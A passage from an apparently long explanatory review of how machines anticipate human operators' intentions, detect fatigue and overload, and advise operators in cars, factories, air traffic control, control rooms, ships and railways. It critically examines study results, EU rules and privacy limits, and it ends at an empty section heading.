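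Eye movements can be useful when there is no time to combine many sensors. *Do eye movements reflect driving manoeuvres* found that different gaze patterns come before different manoeuvres in real traffic. In *Gaze-based Intention Anticipation over Driving Manoeuvres in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Wu, Louw and colleagues used gaze alone to predict what drivers would do in an emergency. In a simulator, a car drove itself at 70 mph behind another car, which suddenly braked. The system alerted the driver, who had about three seconds to brake or move into the left or right lane.

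Their software compares the driver's gaze so far with recordings of other drivers, adjusting for pace as the system that tracked assembly work did. It finds the closest match for each of the three manoeuvres, turns the differences into probabilities and uses them to update a hidden Markov model. With 124 cases from 75 drivers, it predicted the manoeuvre about three seconds ahead with over 90% accuracy. It did better using only fixations, the places where the eyes rested, than using every recorded gaze point. One driver glanced at the right lane but kept looking back at the car ahead, and then braked.

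The result is impressive, but the software only had to choose among three manoeuvres at a moment when the driver had to do something. The test didn't measure whether it could tell if a driver on a quiet road was about to act. With 124 cases, a 90% score is also uncertain by roughly five percentage points either way.

### Workers

Predictions about factory workers usually cover a shorter time. *Rebellion and Obedience* (2019) cites a system that used a motion-tracking camera to predict which object a person was reaching for about half a second before they touched it. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* reports warning times of 54 milliseconds to 2 seconds for systems that use brain waves, pressure bands around the arm or eye tracking. Brain waves can change before the arm starts to move, and the bands detect the muscles working.

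A warning of 54 milliseconds is too short for many purposes. The robot in the earlier distance example needed 0.4 seconds to react and stop, more than seven times as long. With two seconds of warning, it could stop, change its path or fetch a tool.

The same movement can also belong to different tasks, so one system in the review classified the worker's motion, with an accuracy of 96.6% on images of 90 people, and then identified the tool in their hand. Another combined camera images with touch data to distinguish deliberate contact with a robot from accidental contact, and reached a mean accuracy of up to 99% for detecting contact. A robot could then yield to a guiding hand but stop after a bump. According to the review, such systems don't yet distinguish deliberate pushes meant to help the robot from those meant to obstruct it.

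### Air traffic controllers and pilots

Air traffic controllers work with a more limited set of actions, such as changing an aircraft's altitude, speed or course. In one study in the review, two methods that combine many decision trees predicted these actions from aircraft trajectories. Accuracy was above 80% for every type of action and reached 99% for vertical manoeuvres. The aim was to automate some of the predicted tasks and reduce controllers' mental workload.

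Another study trained a neural network on diagrams that show which speeds and directions would bring aircraft into conflict. Models trained on one controller's decisions predicted that controller's strategy significantly better than general models did. This makes sense because there are often several safe ways to separate two aircraft, and controllers prefer different ones.

Researchers have also tried to simulate the thinking behind pilots' actions. ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of human thought that researchers adapt to a particular task. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries* describes its two kinds of memory, one for facts and one for if–then rules such as "if the fire warning is on and the engine is running, shut the engine down". *Tracing Pilots’ Situation Assessment by Neuroadaptive Cognitive Modeling*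 adds that ACT-R simulates fading memories and random variation, and that its models represent average human behaviour.

A model of average behaviour can be poor at predicting what a particular pilot will do. In a flight-simulator study described in *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries*, researchers grouped 13 participants by their reaction times, their actions and where they looked, then used these differences to adjust an ACT-R cognitive model to each person. According to the review, the individual models gave a 37% increase in accuracy when predicting a pilot's first action during a simulated engine fire, and about 13% for the second, compared with a model of standard behaviour. They also predicted reaction times more closely.

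Related work in *A hybrid computational approach to anticipate individuals in sequential problem solving* combines such models with pilots' brain responses to track whether they have noticed and processed a spoken message or alarm. Unlike a record of past actions, this could reveal why a pilot hasn't acted. But someone has to write the rules for every situation, and a test of 13 people in one type of emergency can't show how well the method would work in regular service.

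Machines can also predict what a person misunderstands. In another reviewed experiment, a robot used a hidden Markov model to estimate which rewards its partner in a game knew about. When it found a gap in the partner's knowledge, it explained the missing rule. Compared with the control condition, the pairs won more games and the people had a better experience.

### New people and repeated evidence

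Jain and colleagues tested their network on new manoeuvres, but not necessarily on new drivers. A network trained on the head movements of ten people may do worse with an eleventh. Tonutti, Ruffaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and Subject-Independent Driving Manoeuvre Anticipation through Domain-Adversarial Recurrent Neural Networks*, noted that researchers had paid little attention to adapting such models to new drivers and vehicles. They used domain adaptation, which aims to apply what a model has learned from one source of data to another.

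Some signals vary less from person to person. A gesture system in the review recognised 12 gestures by people it hadn't been trained on, with accuracies between 90% and 100%. Unlike checking a mirror, though, a gesture is meant to communicate. For habits like mirror checks, a personal model may work better, as it did for the controllers. A personal model needs recordings of the person, so a new employee would have to start with the general model.

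Errors can also reinforce each other over time. Wu and colleagues' software adds evidence up to 60 times a second, and each comparison includes all the earlier gaze points, so the same early glance is counted repeatedly. If each comparison raised the odds of braking over one alternative by only 5%, even odds would become about 19 to 1 after a second. The most likely manoeuvre may still be the right one, but its estimated probability can be much too high. The model also assumes that the driver's intention stays the same between gaze points, which makes it slow to detect a change of mind. Wu and colleagues want to relax this assumption.

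### Acting on a wrong forecast

A wrong forecast wastes a little time if the robot slows down because a worker seems about to reach into its path, but it can injure someone if the robot speeds up because the worker seems about to leave. Designers should therefore keep the protective separation distance as the minimum between robot and worker, and use forecasts only to choose better paths and timing within that limit.

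Cars raise a similar problem. Wu and colleagues warn that an assistance system can endanger people if it intervenes against what the driver is trying to do. Whether to act depends on the probability *p* that the forecast is right, the harm *B* that the action prevents if it is, and the harm *C* that it causes if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when

p > C / (B + C)

Tightening a seat belt might prevent ten times as much harm when the forecast is right as it causes when the forecast is wrong, so a probability of about 9% would be enough to justify it. An automatic swerve might cause nine times as much harm when the forecast is wrong as it prevents when the forecast is right, so it would require a probability of 90%. A forecast of 88% would justify tightening the belt but not swerving.

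This calculation only works if forecasts of 88% are right about 88 times in 100. A system that counts one glance as sixty separate pieces of evidence may report 99% when the real probability is much lower, and swerve when it shouldn't. Engineers therefore need to compare the stated probabilities with how often the forecasts come true, preferably for people who weren't in the training data.

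## Detecting fatigue, overload and likely errors in operators

Operator state monitoring estimates a person's fatigue, attention or workload from body signals or behaviour. A machine can then use the estimate to respond before the person makes a dangerous mistake.

### From signal to response

Some driver monitors observe only the car. The first system in a production car, Volvo's Driver Alert System, used a forward-facing camera to follow the car's position in its lane, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*. Many later systems analyse steering movements, often together with journey time and the time of day. According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), a drowsy driver typically makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car's position in the lane varies more.

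Other systems measure the operator's body. A camera can track eyelids and gaze, and a wristband can record pulse. Skin conductance rises when sweat glands become more active, for instance under stress. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, but few drivers would wear an electrode cap for everyday driving.

The software divides these signals into intervals and calculates features for each one. A common feature is PERCLOS, the percentage of time that the eyes are mostly closed. If they are mostly closed for 6 seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 10%. Whether that is high depends on the driver. Suppose one driver averages 4% when alert, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and another averages 9%, with a standard deviation of 3. A reading of 10% is three standard deviations above average for the first driver, but a third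 of one for the second. Some systems therefore start with a learning phase to measure what is normal for the driver.

A classifier then turns the features into an estimate such as "drowsy" or "overloaded". The machine can warn the operator, bring the vehicle to a safe stop, or take over some of the operator's tasks. Taking over tasks can cause them to pass back and forth, because the operator's workload falls and the software may hand the tasks straight back. Designers can prevent this by setting two thresholds. For example, the software could take over tasks when workload exceeds 80 on a 100-point scale and return them only when it drops below 60.

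### Finding out how tired someone really is

To train and test a classifier, researchers need to know the person's actual state, but no instrument measures it directly. The EU's drowsiness rules use the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which test participants rate themselves from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep"). They do this about every five minutes, and each rating covers the previous five minutes.

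Such ratings can be unreliable. Answering a question may wake the person a little, and sleepy people don't always notice how sleepy they are. If a participant's ratings go from 7 to 8 and then down to 6 without any warning from the car, the manufacturer must exclude the data as probably unreliable. The rules also recommend muting the car's warnings during tests, since an alarm could change the participant's next rating. Manufacturers may use EEG, eyelid closure or video instead of self-ratings. If they use video, at least three sleep experts must rate the participant independently.

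Self-reports, task performance and physiology often disagree because they measure different things. A tired driver can stay in lane by trying harder while feeling exhausted. An overloaded operator may drop some tasks and feel better while performance gets worse. Coffee, fear and physical effort can raise the heart rate. The timing also differs, since a microsleep lasts a few seconds but a sleepiness rating covers several minutes. Designers should choose the measure closest to the harm they want to prevent, such as lane position for cars drifting off the road.

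### Results from simulators, laboratories and roads

Of the ten articles on recognising a person's state in *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries*, four concern drivers and none concerns ships or railways. Five of the results are:

| State or event | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsy driving | Brain signals in a driving simulator | 83.67% mean accuracy |
| Distracted driving | Set of images in 10 categories | 95.9% best accuracy |
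| Abnormal events while driving | Heart and breathing signals from real driving | 75% average recall |
| Performance of nuclear control-room operators | Eye tracking, skin conductance and breathing | 75–83% accuracy |
| One of two workload levels | Brain signals, pulse and skin conductance | 86% accuracy |

These percentages are hard to compare. If the categories are equally common, guessing would be right half the time for two workload levels but a tenth of the time for ten kinds of image. The drowsiness result also comes from a simulator, where nodding off isn't dangerous, so participants may fight sleep less than they would on a motorway.

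For the nuclear operators, the researchers trained 100 classifiers on different random samples of the data and combined their outputs. The combined classifier did better than the individual ones, and the researchers tested it on independent data. It was still wrong in roughly a fifth of cases, which is too often for it to be the only basis for deciding whether an operator should stay on duty.

Another experiment used brain signals, eye activity and heart-rate variability to predict how well 24 people did two aviation-related tasks. The model explained 54.3% of the variance in their scores for tracking and 61.7% for predicting collisions, but its errors were still large. If the tracking scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the model's errors would have a standard deviation of nearly 7.

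According to the review, workers respond differently to the same task depending on their skill and their state when they start it. A busy shift that an experienced controller handles easily may overload a trainee. Signals also change over time, so a model that fits an operator in January may fit less well in June.

### Why most alarms can be false

The drowsiness monitor in the earlier example gave mostly false alarms because drowsy moments were rare. The same calculation works for any detector. If *b* is the share of intervals in which the driver is drowsy, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is correct is

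P(drowsy | alarm) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

Suppose the detector flags 95% of the intervals when a driver is drowsy (*s*) and wrongly flags 5% of those when the driver is alert (*f*). In a laboratory dataset where drivers are drowsy in half the intervals, 95% of its alarms are correct. That share falls to 68% if drivers are drowsy in 10% of intervals, and to 16% on an ordinary road where they are drowsy in 1%. With one-minute intervals, a fully alert driver would get about three false alarms an hour.

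Averaging over time reduces false alarms. For example, if the system sounds an alarm only after two positive intervals in a row, and its errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.25%. The system still detects 90% of drowsy periods that last both intervals, and 78% of its alarms are now correct.

However, errors often have a lasting cause, such as sunglasses or naturally narrow eyes. If one false positive raises the chance of another in the next interval to 50%, only 27% of the alarms are correct. Averaging also takes time, but a microsleep requires a response within seconds, because a driver who closes their eyes for three seconds at 100 km/h travels 83 metres.

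Staged warnings become stronger as evidence of drowsiness grows. A 16% probability of drowsiness may justify a quiet message, but not an emergency stop. The driver's reaction to the message then provides more evidence. Suppose an alert driver fails to respond 1% of the time and a drowsy driver 80%. If the driver does not respond, the probability of drowsiness rises from 16% to 94%.

### Vigilance devices in train cabs

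Trains have long checked that drivers are responsive without trying to detect drowsiness. A dead man's device applies the brakes if the driver releases a pedal or handle. A driver who slumps forward could keep the pedal pressed, so many trains also have a vigilance device, which turns on a light and then a buzzer if the driver hasn't touched the controls for a while. If the driver still doesn't respond, the train brakes.

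A vigilance device might turn on its warning light after 60 seconds and apply the brakes 5 seconds later if the driver hasn't responded. At 100 km/h, the train would travel about 1.8 kilometres in that time. A shorter interval would reduce this distance but interrupt the driver more often. A drowsy driver can also keep pressing the button out of habit without watching the signals. Vigilance devices are therefore much better at detecting a driver who has collapsed than one who is tired.

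### Rules for cars

According to the European Commission, driver fatigue is a factor in 10–25% of road crashes in the EU. The EU's rules on drowsiness warning systems have applied since July 2022 to cars, vans, lorries and buses with a top speed above 70 km/h. The system must become active above 70 km/h and warn the driver by level 8 on the sleepiness scale, though it may warn at level 7. Drivers can switch off the warnings, but these come back on when the vehicle is next started.

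The required performance is low. A manufacturer must test the system on at least ten people, and it passes if its average sensitivity, the share of drowsy events it detects, is above 40%. The threshold is 35% for tests on an open road. The Commission justifies this by saying that the technology is relatively immature and that drowsiness affects people in different ways.

An average can also hide large differences between people. A system that caught 80% of events for five people and 5% for another five would pass with an average of 42.5%, although it would barely protect the second group. Manufacturers can instead show that sensitivity is above 20% for a statistically estimated 95% of participants. The Commission prefers this option because it encourages systems that work equally well for all drivers.

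The rules generally require manufacturers to minimise errors but set no numerical limit on false alarms. A system that sounded constantly would have a sensitivity of 100%. The sensitivity calculation also leaves out participants who never become drowsy enough to produce a correct warning or a miss, even though every alarm they receive is false.

Separate rules cover distraction. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), in the version sent to the Council in July 2023, requires a warning when a driver looks down for too long, for example at their lap or a low screen. The limit is 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. At 50 km/h the car travels 49 metres before the warning, but at 49 km/h it can travel 82 metres. The system must give a visual warning together with a sound or a vibration, and may adapt the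 warnings to the driver's behaviour, the road and the weather.

Auto Express reports that Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, now awards 25 points for drowsiness and distraction alerts, up from two before 2026. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a microsleep as closing the eyes for one to two seconds and sleep as closing them for at least three. If the eyes stay closed for six seconds, the car may treat the driver as unresponsive, and it can then earn points for slowing down and stopping safely by itself.

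The protocol gives half a point for a drowsiness warning and 1.5 points for making the car's assistance systems more sensitive when the driver is drowsy. A car that brakes or corrects its steering earlier can help even if the driver ignores the warning. When a driver looks too long at a mirror, the protocol gives points only for this kind of adjustment. This is a sensible response to the base-rate problem, because most glances at mirrors are part of good driving and a small adjustment does little harm if the driver was paying attention.

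Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) explains how laboratories check these claims. To test sleep detection, a driver closes their eyes for up to seven seconds. This checks the camera and the timing of the warning, but not whether the system can recognise a tired person who is still looking at the road. For drowsiness, Euro NCAP relies mainly on the manufacturer's evidence, although it can run its own checks. Test drivers also record irrelevant warnings on public roads, and Euro NCAP can withhold points for features that cause serious problems with driver acceptance. Unlike the EU's sensitivity test, this gives manufacturers a reason to reduce false alarms.

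### Adapting warnings to the driver

Some researchers change the timing of a warning to suit the driver. One system described in *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* used sound recorded by the driver's phone to estimate whether the driver was distracted, and reinforcement learning to adjust its collision warnings. The review reports a 94.28% increase in safety and a 20.97% improvement in the driving experience. Both figures depend on how the researchers scored safety and experience, so the safety figure doesn't mean the system would prevent 94% of crashes.

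Another system predicted how far drivers would stray from a recommended speed and adjusted its advice accordingly. It reduced the variance of the speed error by 53% in a simulator but by only 20% in a real vehicle. The standard deviation fell by about 31% and 11% respectively, so the benefit on the road was roughly a third of that in the simulator.

### Predicting operators' errors

Alert people make errors too. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that human error contributes directly or indirectly to 70–90% of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear plants. Such figures depend heavily on the definition of error, which can include both slips (unintended actions) and mistakes (intended actions that are wrong). It can also include latent errors, such as bad procedures or poor management, which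 may go unnoticed for years and which a camera pointed at the operator won't detect.

A neural network in the review searched sequences of control-panel states for precursors of operator error. Its encoder turns a sequence into a list of numbers, and its decoder produces another sequence from that list. In a plant, similar software could detect that an operator had closed a valve before starting the backup pump, even if the operator was alert. Engineers can also use plant logs to predict how operators will respond to alarms.

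The network reached over 80% on a relaxed measure of accuracy, and for most test cases its output differed from the actual sequence by about 10%. But the researchers used synthetic data, and real crews skip steps for good reasons, improvise when equipment fails and make errors that nobody thought to simulate. The system would need tests on recordings from real control rooms or training simulators before a crew could rely on it.

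Other models estimate the probability of an error from fatigue, task complexity and similar factors. Gursel and colleagues describe a framework that does this with data from nuclear simulators and plant events. Such estimates are more useful for planning breaks or adding a second check to the most dangerous steps than for triggering alarms, because errors can be rare even when operators are tired. If an operator gets a step wrong once in 1,000 attempts and fatigue makes an error five times as likely, the tired operator still gets it right 99.5% of the time, so an alarm before every such step would nearly always be false.

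### Privacy and the ban on inferring emotions

Monitoring workers for fatigue can protect them, but an employer could also use the data to judge or discipline them. The EU's rules for drowsiness and distraction systems in vehicles let these systems continuously record only the data they need to function. The systems may use cameras to detect distraction, but they must not identify the driver.

The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Fatigue isn't an emotion under the Act. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that pain and fatigue are physical states, so a system that warns a professional driver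 or pilot about fatigue doesn't need the exception.

Under the guidelines, employers may use AI to measure workers' anxiety or boredom only if high stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, such as when people work with dangerous machines or chemicals. Employers may not use the data for anything else, including performance assessments. The guidelines don't allow general stress monitoring or software to detect burnout or depression at work. They don't say how to classify mental workload, so it is unclear whether they allow a control-room monitor that infers overload from heart rate.

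The review by Ramos and colleagues includes a webcam system that recognised the emotions of people working with robots, with up to 97.82% accuracy. An EU factory could use it only if it were strictly necessary to protect life or health. Even then, the European Commission expects the employer to limit how long and how widely it uses the system, check for less intrusive alternatives, and consult workers or their representatives where employment law requires it. For many robot cells, a sensor that measures the distance to the worker's hand would be a less intrusive alternative.

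## Machine advice in control rooms, cockpits and ships

Decision support is software that diagnoses a problem or recommends an action but leaves the decision to the operator. It can help someone who is alert and competent but has too many readings to compare, or too little time to find the right page of a manual.

### From alarm to action

When the pressure in a methanol tank at a chemical plant starts to fall, it disturbs the flow, which disturbs temperatures further along, so one fault can set off dozens of alarms. Alarm filtering shows the alarms that need action first and hides less critical ones. Engineers have to decide in advance which alarms to hide, which is risky because an alarm that is only a side effect of one fault may be the first sign of another.

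The software can then look for the cause. A Bayesian network links possible causes to readings through probabilities. Suppose 75% of such pressure drops come from a failed pressure controller and 25% from a failed nitrogen supply. The nitrogen flow reads zero in 10% of controller failures and 90% of supply failures. If it reads zero now, the probability that the supply has failed rises to 75%.

An influence diagram adds the possible actions and the loss from each outcome. Switching to the backup supply unnecessarily might mean a loss of 1 unit, and failing to switch when the main supply is dead might mean a loss of 10. Before anyone checks the flow, the expected loss is 0.75 for switching and 2.5 for waiting. The software should therefore recommend switching, even though a failed controller is still the more likely cause.

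Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe a system that adapts its help to the state of both the plant and the operator. It combines influence diagrams that change over time with a hidden Markov model and deep reinforcement learning. They consider it most useful when many alarms arrive at once, or for junior operators in training.

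Finally, the software retrieves the procedure, shows the steps and ideally explains which readings led to the diagnosis. The operator can follow the advice, reject it or investigate further, and some systems also let operators correct the diagnostic model. A language model would make it easier to search procedures in everyday language, but it could invent a convincing step. It would be safer to have the model find the approved text and show it unchanged.

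### An experiment in a simulated chemical plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested several of these forms of help by adding them one at a time. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant in four groups of 23. The first group had unfiltered alarms and paper procedures. The second had filtered alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of these plus an AI adviser. The adviser detected faults early, warned of their consequences and gave a shortened procedure adapted to the situation.

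Each participant dealt with three faults. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime. In the hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor amid a flood of alarms. The operator couldn't repair the fault from the control room and had to keep the reactor stable for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague in the plant would presumably have fixed it.

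The analysis covers 87 participants. Filtering the alarms made little difference with the two easier faults, but in the hardest scenario significantly fewer people failed, and participants kept the reactor under control for longer. Moving the procedures to the screen shortened the response to the first fault but otherwise changed little.

The AI adviser helped people react to and recover from the two easier faults much sooner than the group with on-screen procedures alone. They also had fewer alarms and better overall performance ratings. With the second fault, the consequences for the plant were also less serious. But the share of people who failed didn't differ significantly between the groups in any of the three scenarios. In the hardest one, the only significant difference was that people with the adviser acknowledged more alarms.

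The experiment includes 96 such comparisons between neighbouring groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about five would look significant by chance even if none of the support had any effect. The adviser's effects on speed are too strong to be explained by this, but the evidence that filtering reduced failures is weaker (p = 0.034). The accuracy results are harder to interpret because Amazu and colleagues define accuracy as a squared error, so a higher number should mean a worse setting, yet they describe higher values as better. They also replaced six missing values with zero, which would be a perfect score on that scale.

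They then estimated each group's probability of success with two statistical models, which disagree about the hardest fault:

| Fault | Model | Unfiltered alarms | Filtered alarms | Plus on-screen procedures | Plus AI adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | Bayesian network | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| | Logistic regression | 94% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Nitrogen supply | Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
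| | Logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reactor cooling | Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| | Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

Filtered alarms with paper procedures did best against the cooling fault in the Bayesian network, but the AI adviser did best in the logistic regression. The regression treats the group number as a scale from 1 to 4 with one coefficient, so it largely assumes that each extra form of support changes the odds in the same direction, and it can't easily show that one addition helped and the next did harm. The Bayesian network is more convincing here, although the groups are small. Among 21 people, the difference between 36% and 31% is about one person.

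The experiment didn't test the adviser with paper procedures, so it doesn't show whether that combination would have done better. Experienced operators might also react differently from students, because they need less help or know when to ignore the adviser.

### Predicting failures from plant logs

Control rooms already record when operators open displays, acknowledge alarms and change settings. Such logs could replace the eye trackers and electrode caps that many operators find intrusive. Amazu and colleagues used the simulator's logs to predict which attempts would fail. Their Bayesian network predicted 89.5% of outcomes correctly and identified 78% of the failures, compared with 86% and 71% for the logistic regression. About 28% of attempts failed, so always predicting success would have been correct about 72% of the time.

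The number of alarms was the best predictor in the Bayesian network, followed by the scenario. How quickly people first reacted had almost no predictive value in the models. When the researchers added questionnaires to the regression, people's ratings of their own situation awareness and workload became important, and the number of alarms was no longer a predictor.

The number of alarms is less useful as an early warning than it seems, because the logs count alarms over the whole scenario. In the cooling scenario, an attempt failed if it set off the highest temperature alarm, and that alarm is included in the count. A useful warning system would have to predict failure from the first few minutes, while the operator can still prevent it.

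### DLR's digital air traffic controller

Busy airspace sectors in Europe usually have two controllers, one who talks to pilots and one who coordinates with neighbouring sectors. Because controllers are scarce, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has been looking for ways to let one person do both jobs.

Its first trial, in autumn 2023, used six support tools. They highlighted conflicts expected within five minutes, automatically accepted harmless requests from neighbouring sectors, listed aircraft due to leave the sector, mapped expected traffic density, signalled some events with sounds and proposed new routes on request. Hunger, Böhm and colleagues (2025), in *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency*, compared one controller using these tools with a pair of controllers without them. Seven controllers from Germany and Austria took part in the simulation, which ran at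 40% and 80% of the sector's declared capacity (the maximum number of aircraft it may accept in a given period).

Aircraft in the sector had to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The pairs had seven violations in 11 runs, six of them in heavy traffic, while the single controllers had none in 14 runs. These counts leave out seven cases, five with single controllers, in which the aircraft were at least 988 feet apart vertically, because altitude readings can be off by 200 feet.

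The difference in violations wasn't statistically significant, and the tools may not have caused it. Single controllers could send most instructions to every aircraft as text and got replies about as fast as by radio. Pairs had to speak, and in heavy traffic the controller who dealt with the pilots talked to them for about ten minutes of each 47-minute run, compared with less than one minute for a single controller. In real operations, text messages currently have a usual response time of two minutes, which could remove much of this advantage.

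In light traffic, single controllers handed over more aircraft at the wrong altitude, an average of 5.8 per run compared with 4.3 for the pairs. Hunger and colleagues suggest that a second controller would have caught some of these errors, since checking handovers is that person's main job. In heavy traffic, the averages were 9.3 for single controllers and 10 for the pairs. These differences were not significant either.

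DLR calculates that one controller managing 80% of the traffic two can handle together handles 60% more per person than the pair. Another estimate in the same paper implies that one controller could manage 62.5% without new tools, and the gain over that baseline is only 28%.

The large number of tools also created extra work. DLR therefore developed the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), which goes beyond advice and handles some of the flights itself. Engel, Jung and Wozny (2025) explain in *Cost-Effectiveness of the “Digital Air Traffic Controller”* that DIRC can guide an aircraft through the sector, change its altitude, resolve conflicts and hand it over to the next sector. It doesn't need approval for every action, but it is meant to ask the human controller for help when a flight becomes too complex.

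DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that, in simulations, human and digital controllers together managed up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum. The simulations were part of LOKI, a four-year DLR project on collaboration between people and AI in aviation. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes the same level, 125% of declared capacity, as safe and efficient in exercises with European controllers. Bruder (2024), LOKI's scientific lead, scheduled a validation study with controllers for autumn 2025.

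Neither DLR announcement gives the number of controllers, what they were compared with, or how many times aircraft came too close to each other. Without a comparison, we can't tell how much of the extra traffic a person could have handled without DIRC for the length of a simulation. The word "safely" also means little without a count of these separation violations. The claim is worth following up, but it is much weaker evidence than the 2023 trial, which was itself small.

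Engel and colleagues credit DIRC with the result at 80% of capacity, but that result came from the 2023 trial, which tested the six tools, not DIRC. Partly on this basis, they assume that DIRC could take over 35% of controllers' work and save up to €560 million a year in staff costs across Europe. They acknowledge that DIRC is still a prototype and that nobody has fully evaluated it in real conditions.

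A controller working with DIRC also has to take over when it reaches its limits. Diedrich (2026), in *Vergleich verschiedener Degradierungsverfahren von hohen Automationsstufen in der Flugsicherung*, compares ways of reducing the automation step by step when this happens. All of them require the controller to know what DIRC has already done. Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues (2025), in *Synergies in the Skies*, therefore focus on the shared mental model, a common understanding of the traffic and of who is dealing with which aircraft.

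### Advice in the cockpit

Airliners have long carried a system that warns of other aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend. In 2002, two aircraft were approaching each other over Überlingen in southern Germany. The system told one crew to climb, but the controller told them to descend. They followed the controller, while the other crew descended as their system advised, and the aircraft collided. Hunger and colleagues cite the high workload of the controller, who was working alone, as one of the causes. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system if it contradicts a controller.

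This system has one narrow task, and the two aircraft's systems coordinate so that they don't both issue a climb instruction. Newer assistants consider many more factors. The LOKI project's Intelligent Pilot Assistance System (IPAS) helps crews choose another route or an alternate airport when time is short. DLR calls it a demonstrator and reports no figures on whether pilots make better decisions with it.

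Other assistants are also still in trials. In July 2025, DLR (2025) tested a display for sharing tasks between a pilot and a digital assistant at different levels of automation. Initial results suggested that the display could be useful if pilots could use it flexibly. Later that year, DLR (2025) completed a study of an assistant for flights with one pilot at the controls, as part of the European project JARVIS. JARVIS also has an assistant for air traffic controllers. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports on a test of it at the French civil aviation university, ENAC.

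### Ships and railways

Ships' radars commonly calculate how close another vessel will come. If *p* is the other ship's position relative to one's own and *w* is its relative velocity, the time until the closest approach is

t = −(p · w) / (w · w)

and the distance at that moment is the length of p + wt. Suppose another ship is 4 nautical miles to the east and 3 to the north, and its relative motion is 12 knots west and 10 knots south. It will be closest in about 19 minutes, at a distance of about 470 metres. The officer can then try out a turn on the radar before making it.

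The calculation assumes that neither ship changes course. Software that recommends a turn has to predict what the other ship will do, follow the collision regulations, and avoid creating a collision risk with a third vessel. The officer may also have information that the software lacks, such as an agreement just made by radio.

Bayesian networks can estimate the risk of an accident from factors such as visibility, traffic and crew experience. They can be misleading if engineers build them only from accident reports. For example, 60% of collisions might happen at night. The risk at night would then be 1.5 times the daytime risk if half of all traffic sailed at night, but the two risks would be equal if 60% of it did. Accident reports don't show how much traffic sails at night, because they leave out uneventful voyages.

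On railways, similar software can advise a dispatcher which of two delayed trains should go first. Railways normally have interlocking, separate safety equipment that prevents signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes. Bad advice about the order of trains therefore usually causes a delay rather than a collision. This makes dispatching a relatively safe place to try new decision support.

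### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems it doesn't report. In a typical experiment, two groups have the same instruments, but only one also has an aid that is nearly always right. On a few occasions, the aid fails to report a real problem or recommends something that the instruments contradict. People with the aid tend to miss more of the unreported problems than people without it, and some follow the wrong recommendation despite having the correct reading in front of them.

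Average results can hide this effect. Suppose an adviser is correct on 98% of ordinary faults but only 40% of unusual ones, while an operator working alone is correct on 90% and 70%. If 5% of faults are unusual, an operator who always follows the adviser will be correct on 95% of all faults, up from 89%, but will get 60% of the unusual ones wrong, up from 30%.

The formaldehyde experiment didn't deliberately include wrong advice, so its results can't show how often people would have followed such advice. Amazu and colleagues still warn against relying too much on the adviser, because it helped so little with the hardest fault. Designers should test advisers on rare and confusing faults separately, and include some cases where the advice is wrong.

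### Explanations and familiar advice

One possible remedy is for the machine to explain its advice. An explanation is most useful if the operator can check it. An operator who reads "The nitrogen flow is zero, so the supply has probably failed" can check the flow meter, whereas "92% confidence" gives them nothing to check. Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive, especially when the operator has no time to check it.

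The LOKI project found that people's trust depends on more than how well a system performs. DLR also emphasises clear information about what the AI can and can't do, suitable training, and the gradual introduction of new functions. These measures are reasonable, but more trust is not always better. Bach and colleagues noted that people sometimes do worse with the decision aids they trust most. A good explanation should help an operator reject bad advice as well as accept good advice.

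Another remedy is to match the advice to the operator's own style. Personal models predicted air traffic controllers' decisions better than general models did. A similar pattern appeared at Halden, a Norwegian research facility with a simulated nuclear control room. According to Amazu and colleagues, models there classified workload from speech and system logs with 61% accuracy for crews and 72% on average when trained on a single operator.

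Advice that matches an operator's usual approach is easier to understand and probably easier to accept, but an adviser that imitates the operator will also repeat some of the operator's mistakes. If the operator and the adviser are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. If the adviser repeats 80% of the operator's errors, both will be wrong in 8% of cases. A better adviser would diagnose the problem independently, work out which actions are safe, and then suggest the safe action that best suits the operator's style.

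### Rules for aviation and nuclear power

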